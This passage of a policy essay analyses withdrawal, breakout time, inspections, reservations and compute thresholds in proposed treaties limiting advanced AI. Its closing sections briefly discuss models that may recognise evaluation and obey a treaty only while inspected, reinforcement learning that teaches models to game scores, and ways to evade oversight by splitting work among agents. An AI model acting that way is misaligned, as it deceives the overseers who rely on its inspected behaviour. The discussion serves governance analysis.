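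The weak point comes after five years, when the limit apparently lapses if the members agree on nothing. A government that wants to resume the race then only has to reject every proposed condition. Companies that expect this could spend the last year preparing large training runs. Finke recognises this danger and suggests that a chosen group of members might approve the conditions if unanimity seems unlikely.

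Finke bases his notice period on one scenario, in which a country outside the agreement that used to be far behind obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build a data centre for them. Members need to be free of the limit by the time the data centre is finished. The fastest construction of such a facility so far took about four months, so Finke recommends four months' notice. That is fairly short, since only about 28 per cent of the 86 notice periods in Koremenos and Nau's sample were four months or less.

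Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no country outside the treaty had a realistic chance of developing advanced AI. He cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and the disputed exits from the NPT and the ABM Treaty. The naval treaty is weaker support than he suggests, because any member could end it from 1936 onwards, and Japan did. Its example supports barring exit for a fixed period, which is roughly what a five-year term without a withdrawal clause would do.

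Leaving out the clause would not remove every argument for exit, either. Finke expects that a government would most likely cite the rise of an outside rival as a fundamental change of circumstances under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The claim would probably fail, because the government could hardly call the danger unforeseen if negotiators had debated it.

### Seven hours to the limit

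Breakout time is how long a state that stops complying needs to gain the capability the treaty was meant to prevent. Suppose a departing state has 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 calculations a second, roughly the speed of an H100. Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they achieve 40 per cent of that speed. Together they would perform 4 × 10^19 calculations a second (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4). They would perform 10^24 calculations (FLOP) in 25,000 seconds, or about 7 hours, and 10^26 in about 29 days.

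These times are minimums, since developers also need data, tested software and further training afterwards, though a state could prepare much of this before its notice expired. Passing 10^24 FLOP would not by itself give the state an unusually powerful model. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation. The 29-day figure better indicates how soon the state could train a model close to the most advanced ones.

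Notice alone does little to prevent a race. Under Miotti's terms, the departing state waits six months but keeps its chips in place, so it can exceed the limit on its first day outside the treaty. Partners that give notice a week later can do the same a week after it does, with their own chips and software ready. In the shared fishery, notice worked because the neighbour could lift its own catch limit in time, but with AI that response is the race the treaty was meant to prevent. Notice mainly gives the other states time to persuade the departing state to stay, and six months may be enough for that.

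Removing the chips first makes a much larger difference, even if the state manages to hide some of them.

| Chips the state still has | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 16 | 5 years | 500 years |

A state that hid 1 per cent of its chips could still break the 10^24 limit within a month, but would need years for a run of 10^26. Inspectors would therefore have to find almost all of a state's chips to enforce the lower limit, but only most of them to enforce the higher one.

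To go faster, the state would need new chips. MIRI points out that only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and that Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all AI processors. If the countries that control these companies stayed in the treaty, they could refuse to supply the departing state. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure if the world had decommissioned its AI chips and the industry that makes them. Their draft treaty keeps the chips and the industry under supervision so that people can keep using existing AI, so a departing state might recover sooner by smuggling or seizing chips.

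Better training methods would shorten all these times. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If that continued for five years, a result that now takes 29 days would take less than three hours. A cap on training would not stop this progress, though it would probably slow it, because researchers test many ideas on large models. MIRI's draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training, and this restriction is among its most controversial provisions.

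The breakout figures also show that Finke's link between notice and construction time fails under a lower cap. He assumes a cap of about what one American data centre contributes to a leading training run. Under the 10^24 FLOP cap in the other two drafts, an outside country would need to run only 1,000 chips for a month. The chips would have cost about 31 million dollars at 2025 prices and would fit into an existing building. With no data centre to build, four months' notice would be too long for his purpose.

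Twelve months would be worse still for a member that feared an outsider. If the outsider finished a data centre with 100,000 chips four months into the notice period, the member would have to wait another eight, long enough for its rival to complete eight training runs of 10^26 FLOP. Finke's short notice protects a member threatened by an outsider. MIRI's draft instead uses long notice to protect the remaining members from one that leaves, which is workable only because the draft relies on other means to stop outsiders from building the data centre.

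### Making sure the chips go

MIRI's withdrawal article gives the departing state a year to surrender or disable its chips but sets no timetable within that year. Until the state does so, it could stop cooperating and reach the treaty's limit in seven hours. Requiring it to shut down its largest clusters in the first weeks would remove most of this risk. But a government that had already decided to race would probably either give no notice or announce an immediate exit, as North Korea did in 2003.

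For that reason Scher and colleagues list stronger methods that members could adopt before anyone wants to leave:

- The United States and China could install switches in each other's clusters that let either country shut them down permanently.
- Manufacturers could build locks into new chips, so that the chips work only while several countries keep renewing their licences.
- Members could place important AI infrastructure in other countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if the owner left.

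Each method creates a new danger. A shutdown switch would be tempting to use as a weapon in an ordinary war, when the clusters might be running hospitals or banks, and a false alarm could trigger it. Licences are safer because members could let them lapse gradually, but they do not cover chips that companies have already sold. A small host country might not be able to refuse a great power that came to take back its property.

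In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of a research group propose another approach, a "hardwired pause". Manufacturers would stop making chips suitable for training and instead make chips that can only run approved models, some with a particular model built into the circuits. Governments would phase out the older chips as replacements arrived. A state that left after the changeover would keep its AI services but have few chips to train successors. This seems the most promising answer to sudden exit, because it does not depend on the departing state's cooperation in its final year. However, it offers little protection during the changeover. The group would also still allow some training chips in internationally governed research centres, so the location of those centres would matter a great deal.

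### Force against a state that has left

Under MIRI's draft, a member may take Protective Actions if it has credible evidence that any state, inside or outside the agreement, is building superintelligence or is about to try. Protective Actions include cyber sabotage, seizure of chip clusters and military attacks on AI hardware. Except in an emergency, the member must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the member may not use it to take territory or change a government. The member must publicly name its targets and the conditions for stopping. The other members promise not to retaliate, and the Executive Council reviews the action afterwards.

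Scher and colleagues justify this as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which they say may require action in advance because superintelligence could develop so fast. This reading is contestable because Article 51 recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack, however dangerous the result might be. A treaty also cannot take away the rights of a state that never joined it. The claim is a little stronger against a former member, because it accepted the rule while it belonged and treaties can keep some duties in force after exit. But the UN Charter's ban on force prevails over other treaties, so a state's earlier consent would be a doubtful legal basis for bombing it. The treaty article can still stop the remaining members from punishing the one that attacks.

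The draft's historical examples also suggest that states are more likely to use force against countries without nuclear weapons. The United States and Britain bombed Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors, and Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. North Korea, which tested a nuclear weapon after leaving the NPT, faced sanctions, which Scher and colleagues concede did not stop its programme. A threat to bomb data centres would be believable against a small country, but against the United States or China it would risk nuclear war.

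Scher and colleagues reply that governments that understood the danger would act against a rogue project whatever the treaty's terms. In their view, open rules make deterrence clearer and abuse harder. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that the agreement is meant to avoid war by offering inspections, a way to settle disputes and an orderly exit. The point about clearer deterrence is reasonable, but a published list of permitted attacks could make a government less willing to join, or quicker to hide its chips.

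### Would a great power sign?

In an online discussion of MIRI's draft, one reader asked what superpower would hand over power it might never get back. A member of the team replied that negotiators would fight over the withdrawal terms, that the team had no special expertise in them, and that he was not very confident in the particular wording.

MIRI's main answer is that its draft assumes at least some leaders already fear superintelligence. A country that joined could run existing AI models on supervised chips, while one that stayed out would get no chips and might face sabotage if it tried to train advanced models. MIRI also proposes banning imports of AI services from non-members and helping poorer members pay for monitoring.

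These incentives should work fairly well on small and medium-sized countries, which cannot make advanced chips themselves. They should work much less well on the United States and China, which would lead the coalition. American companies design most AI chips, and factories in friendly countries make them. If the United States left and its allies followed or did nothing, nobody could cut off its chip supply. If China left, it would lose access to foreign suppliers, which it has been slow to replace. The same exit clause would therefore constrain China more than the United States, which gives China reason to demand shutdown switches or to stay out.

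Leaving would also be expensive. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs about $3 billion at 2025 prices, and the same chips run AI services that companies and public bodies already use. A state with an honest complaint, perhaps that inspectors were stealing its industrial secrets, would have to give up AI it had before the treaty existed. In effect, MIRI's terms would keep limiting a state's AI after it left the agreement. Letting the state keep chips that cannot train new models would reduce this loss without shortening the breakout time.

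A government might still accept strict exit terms if it feared its partner's leaving more than it valued its own freedom to leave. That would be most likely if it thought the race could kill everyone, since winning would then be worth nothing. A government that saw AI mainly as a source of wealth and military power, and expected to win the race, would refuse. Disagreement over exit terms therefore comes largely from disagreement over how dangerous advanced AI is, which better treaty drafting will not resolve.

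### The case against a treaty now

The United States and China are still far from any such bargain. In September 2026 they agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also plan a channel for reporting dangerous incidents. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks this may be close to the most their relationship allows. In November President Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence and called the technology "almost completely good" (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December that there was little hope of a binding treaty on the pace of AI for now. He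 proposes an international standards body instead, modelled on those that oversee global finance.

MIRI agrees that governments are not ready. It expects a crisis or a change in public opinion to come first, and suggests starting with joint declarations, secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs. Countries could use that period to test the locks and inspections that a safe exit would need, so even people who want a strict treaty have some reason to support this gradual approach.

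Others think the limits themselves are a mistake. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up useful AI, end the American lead, impose costs on industry and create powers that governments could abuse. Some safety researchers add that a broad ban on AI research would slow safety research, which includes experiments on more capable models. They would rather see development continue under close supervision. One of them reported that such treaty regimes often broke down in war games, which is a reason not to count on a pause lasting decades.

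Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that American promises to defend allies did far more than the NPT to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Five states had recognised nuclear arsenals when the treaty took effect, and four more have acquired the bomb since. Of those four, only North Korea left the treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, so the nuclear record is weaker evidence about exit than it seems. It is still a problem for MIRI's plan, because MIRI hopes for at least as many members as the NPT has while also arguing that a single project anywhere could be fatal. By that standard, even one state following North Korea's example would be too many, which explains why MIRI's draft treaty goes so far beyond earlier treaties in what it would do to a state that leaves.

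One argument is that the United States doesn't need a treaty to slow down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy, so the United States might keep much of its lead. A government can repeal its own law at any time, so a national limit needs no withdrawal clause but gives other countries little assurance that it will last.

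## Which exceptions could a treaty limiting advanced AI carry?

A government that objects to one part of an AI treaty may ask for an exception instead of leaving. Whether its partners should grant one depends on how much harm a single exception can do. In the fishing treaty, a state that excuses itself from a cut of 20 tonnes adds 20 tonnes to the catch, and the other members' restraint still helps the stock. But a treaty meant to prevent even one dangerous AI system could be defeated for everyone by one member's large training run. An exception from such a treaty is safe only if the member using it still cannot carry out such a run undetected.

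That rules out an escape clause for the training limit itself. If a member with 100,000 advanced chips suspended the limit for a month, it could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP and keep the model after complying again. A general exclusion for national security, like the one in the Council of Europe's AI convention, would be worse because it has no end date.

### Refusing an inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans a whole class of weapons and sends inspectors to factories and military sites. Under the rule reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article XXII Reservations*, states may not make reservations to the articles, and may make reservations to the annexes only if they are compatible with the convention's object and purpose. The articles contain the main duties, including the duty to accept a "challenge inspection" when another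 member suspects cheating, and the annexes contain the detailed procedures.

The United States ratified the convention in April 1997. Since it could not make a reservation to the articles, Congress wrote several exceptions into the 1998 law that carries out the convention at home:

- The president may refuse any inspection that he or she decides may threaten national security, under a section published on govinfo, the government's site for official documents.
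- The president may reject an individual inspector, for example as a risk to the country's security or "economic well-being", and no court may review the decision, according to another section on govinfo.
- Samples that inspectors collect in the United States may not go to a laboratory abroad.

No inspection may take place unless a domestic body, the United States National Authority, authorises it, according to CounselStack's *Authority to conduct inspections*.

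The rule on inspectors is the least troubling, since the convention lets members turn down proposed inspectors. The power to refuse an inspection is a self-judging exception to a duty to which the convention allows no reservations. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state cannot use its own law to excuse a breach, so a refusal could put the United States in violation. But for a government that wants an exception, a domestic law has an advantage over a reservation, because other parties get no formal notice and no twelve-month period to object. They can only protest or pass similar laws of their own.

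The Chemical Weapons Convention can survive an exception like this. Inspectors could still visit the country's other plants, and a small hidden stock of nerve gas would not give its owner power over every other state.

The same power would do much more damage to checks on data centres. Under the earlier assumptions about chip speed, a site with 10,000 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in about three days. A president who refused an inspection for a week would give the operators time to finish a forbidden run, copy the model elsewhere and delete the records. Inspectors who arrived later might find no evidence, because a finished computation may not leave the kind of traces that chemicals often do.

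The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI appears stricter because it would require a government to open a suspected site within 24 hours. But the United States and China could each veto an inspection of their own sites. The inspected state must also approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. These terms would give the two leading powers roughly the same right to refuse inspections that Congress gave the American president, but openly, in the treaty itself.

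An exception that lets states keep evidence at home is easier to accommodate. MIRI's draft already forbids inspectors to take data or storage devices out of a training facility. They can examine code and data on site and ask the operator to rerun a declared computation to see whether the result matches. The rerun is a useful check only if the inspectors trust the computer that performs it. The two governments could examine and seal a small set of chips in advance for this purpose. The evidence would then stay in the country, but the inspected state would not control the test.

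The draft also allows lighter checks at sensitive sites, with more automatic monitoring and less access for foreigners. An intelligence agency might accept meters that record power use, or slow network cables that let chips run existing models but not train large new ones. If monitoring still does not show what the chips are doing, the operator must switch them off. This is a sensible compromise, since a government could keep inspectors away from its most secret work but would lose the use of the AI chips there.

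MIRI's draft has no article on reservations, so the Vienna Convention's default rules would apply. Those rules might still give some protection, because the competent body of an international organisation must accept any reservation to the organisation's founding treaty. Here that body would presumably be the council run by the United States and China. But lawyers could argue over whether the coalition in the draft counts as an organisation. A two-sentence ban on reservations, modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, would avoid that argument, although a legislature could still write exceptions into domestic law, as the American law shows.

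### Who has to join first

A rule on entry into force is also a hedge, because it lets a state ratify without taking on any duties until other states have joined. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has a stricter rule than most treaties. An annex names 44 states that took part in the final stage of negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors, and the treaty enters into force 180 days after the last of them ratifies.

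China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty but did not ratify it. India, North Korea and Pakistan did not sign. During the negotiations, India said it would stay out and objected to a clause that made the treaty's entry into force depend on its ratification. Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023, which raised the number of missing required ratifications to nine. More than 170 states have ratified, and a network of stations already monitors for explosions, but members cannot demand on-site inspections until the treaty enters into force.

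The Chemical Weapons Convention instead took effect 180 days after any 65 states had ratified it. Hungary was the 65th, in late 1996, which set the start date as 29 April 1997. The United States ratified four days before then. This rule put pressure on hesitant governments because the convention would start with or without them, whereas any government on the test ban's list can block that treaty by not ratifying it.

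A short list of named states is much safer than a long one. Suppose each named state has a 98 per cent chance of ratifying within ten years, and each decides independently. The chance that all ratify is 96 per cent with two named states, but only about 41 per cent with 44 (0.98^44). Real governments watch one another, so the exact figures are only illustrative.

An AI treaty that named only the United States and China would protect each from having to stop while the other continued. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has written that if the United States slows by more than its lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Naming both countries would make that question less pressing, because neither would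 have to slow down first.

A treaty between the United States and China would also cover most of the immediate competition. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next competitor might need a couple of years to catch up. Other states would therefore have to join eventually, but the treaty could start without them.

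Either country could hold up the treaty for everyone, or demand concessions for ratifying, while its companies kept training larger models. The wait would be especially wasteful if ChinaTalk is right that the United States could regulate alone without losing its lead. Each step up in capability takes several times more computing than the last, so American companies that gave up a large share of their computing would lose less ground than one might expect. Negotiators could make the delay less harmful through provisional application, in which the two governments would start declaring their data centres and trying out inspections on signature, and only the training limit would wait for both ratifications.

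MIRI's draft has no article on entry into force either. Under the Vienna Convention's default rule, a treaty without one takes effect only when every state that negotiated it has consented. If 20 states negotiated the treaty, each would have a veto, though perhaps none of them intended that.

### Limits that depend on a finding of danger

Some governments doubt that advanced AI is dangerous enough to justify a ban, but might accept a duty that begins only when the danger appears. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty along these lines. A developer whose model exceeds a compute threshold must undergo audits of the model, its protection against theft and the company's decision-making. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, oversees the audits and can order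 a pause if it finds the risks unacceptable.

Crossing the threshold therefore triggers scrutiny, and the institutes then decide whether development stops. A sceptical government can sign expecting that no pause will ever come, while a worried one gets inspectors and a legal power to stop development. Both could accept the same text for years, until the institutes had to make their first serious decision.

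There is little agreement on where to set such a threshold. In the proposals Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, the lowest thresholds ranged from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. Some proposals set more than one threshold. A draft by Tolga Bilge would let only a joint international laboratory train models above 10^23 FLOP, and would ban training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP altogether.

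The second step is harder, because tests of AI models are still unreliable. Slightly rewording a question can change a model's score considerably, and testers cannot think of every way a model might cause harm. The British institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, points out that a model that fails a test of biological knowledge probably cannot help anyone build a weapon, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. He suggests tests that would convince a policymaker, such as a controlled trial of whether people without training get further towards a biological weapon with the model's help.

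Many results will be inconclusive, so the outcome will often depend on who bears the burden of proof. If the institutes must show that a model is dangerous, the developer can continue whenever the results are unclear. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose that the developer must instead show that the model is safe, which would stop the work in those cases. Governments that are sceptical of the danger will want the burden to fall on the institutes, while worried governments will want it to fall on developers, so the disagreement that the condition was meant to postpone may return as a dispute over the burden of proof.

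The treaty would also need a rule for disagreements among the institutes. If each one judged only its own country's companies, the most lenient institute would set the standard for everyone. If any single institute could order a pause, a government could use its own to hold back a foreign competitor. A vote that excluded the developer's home institute would avoid both problems, although governments would find it hard to let foreigners pause work at their most valuable companies.

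Even a fair panel might find its decisions hard to defend in public. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the independent evaluator METR describes examining confidential evidence on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The company let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. An institute that ordered a pause because of such evidence would be asking other governments to trust its judgment.

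### Keeping a threshold up to date

MIRI's draft sets fixed compute thresholds, with different rules for each range. Developers may train models below 10^22 FLOP without permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24, they must submit their code and data in advance, use only approved methods and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Above 10^24, training is illegal. Further training of existing models has a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP, because many of them already exceed the 10^24 limit.

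Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Computing is easier to count in advance, but better methods get more ability out of each calculation. If the computing needed for a given result keeps falling to a third each year, then in three years a training run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what now takes 2.7 × 10^25. After a little over four years, the ban would have to start at 10^22 FLOP to have its original effect. By the draft's calculation, 16 chips can do that much in about a week, and a cluster of 16 is small enough to escape monitoring.

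The draft therefore allows changes at three speeds. If waiting would endanger security, the head of its technical body can change a threshold immediately, but only for 30 days. After that, the change needs approval from both the United States and China on the Executive Council. The technical body can also propose ordinary changes, which either country can veto. Amendments to the articles take effect once the council agrees and bind every member without ratification.

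Members outside the council may suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they have no vote and no right to opt out. They would have less protection than members of the ozone treaty, where binding changes need majorities of both rich and poor countries. Their only remedy would be to leave the treaty and give up their large chip clusters.

Letting members opt out of a lower threshold, as states can with changes to the health regulations, would be worse. The state that opted out could use the latest methods at the old limit, and so train a more capable model than anyone could when the treaty began. But the veto has a similar flaw, because if either country blocks a reduction, the old limit remains for everybody and weakens each year as methods improve. Negotiators could instead have the threshold fall by a set proportion every year unless both countries agreed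 to stop it. That might make the limit too strict if the draft's restrictions on research succeeded in slowing progress, but the two countries could correct that mistake later, which they could not do once a dangerous model had been trained.

Recent evidence from the industry makes fixed compute thresholds look weaker still. Anthropic's statement of 4 December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), reports that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Most of the company's 2026 Claude models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some of the world's most capable. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 FLOP could miss such models (IT之家, *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*). Since June the company has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP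 for large developers.

This is a stronger objection to high thresholds than to MIRI's, which is a hundred times lower than 10^26 and comes with limits on research into better methods. It also supports MIRI's view that a cap on computing cannot work for long without such limits.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested another measure, pretraining loss, which records how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training (lower is better). Each company would promise not to go below a given loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan objects that the measure ignores the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve problems and carry out tasks. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for four OpenAI models. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

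| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. It might also have pushed companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to get high scores in ways its developers did not want.

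A limit based on loss would also become outdated quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss on a fixed sample of its own code fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Negotiators who set a limit 0.1 below the current level would have expected it to last four and a half years at the old rate. At the new rate, OpenAI would reach it in less than eight months, long before MIRI's first review conference.

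Kaplan prefers a combination of measures, including capability tests after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors who work inside the company. A treaty could require permission for training runs above a computing threshold and use test results to decide when to lower it. MIRI's draft does this in part, since its technical body may test models trained within the limits and revise the limits accordingly. Governments would still have to agree on what the results meant, so this approach would share the difficulties of the conditional treaty.

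### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

A government can also weaken a limit through a loophole in the text. Suppose it wants to train a model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP under a treaty that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. It splits the training into four runs of 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP, each continuing from the last, and claims that every run is legal. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, could find such loopholes much faster than lawyers can close them.

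*Treaty-Following AI*, an article published by the Institute for Law & AI, proposes using the agents themselves to solve this problem. States would agree on a treaty text and design their official agents to obey instructions except where doing so would breach it. An agent told to arrange the four runs would interpret the limit in light of the treaty's purpose, recognise the runs as one and refuse, but it would still do its other work. The agents could apply the Vienna Convention's ordinary rules of interpretation or follow a special tribunal's rulings. The state would be legally responsible for its agents' actions, without the agents becoming legal persons.

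The main attraction is that partners might need less intrusive monitoring, because they would check once how an agent works instead of watching every order a ministry gives it. A state could also use the method to make a long-term promise more believable, such as a promise to share AI's benefits with poorer countries.

It would be hard to prove that the government is using the same agent its partners examined. A ministry could keep a second agent without the restriction, or ask its human staff to arrange the forbidden runs. Detecting either would require the kind of access to data centres that the proposal is supposed to reduce. A government could also divide the work among several agents so that none of them had enough information to detect a breach.

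A more basic objection is that developers do not yet know how to make an agent follow a text reliably. Scher and colleagues argue that current training methods cannot dependably give a model a chosen goal, which is why they want a treaty. Kaplan warns that models are getting better at recognising when someone is evaluating them, so an agent might respect the treaty during an inspection and ignore it afterwards. The article accepts that serious technical, legal and political problems remain. It also sets aside agents that private companies use, which is a large gap because companies train most advanced models.

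These objections are weaker for modest uses. An agent that handles export licences could refuse a shipment of chips to a country outside the treaty, and officials could check its decisions against customs records. But even a perfectly obedient agent would apply the treaty's exceptions as well as its duties. If the text exempted whatever a government considered necessary for its security, the agent would have to accept the government's word and start the training run.
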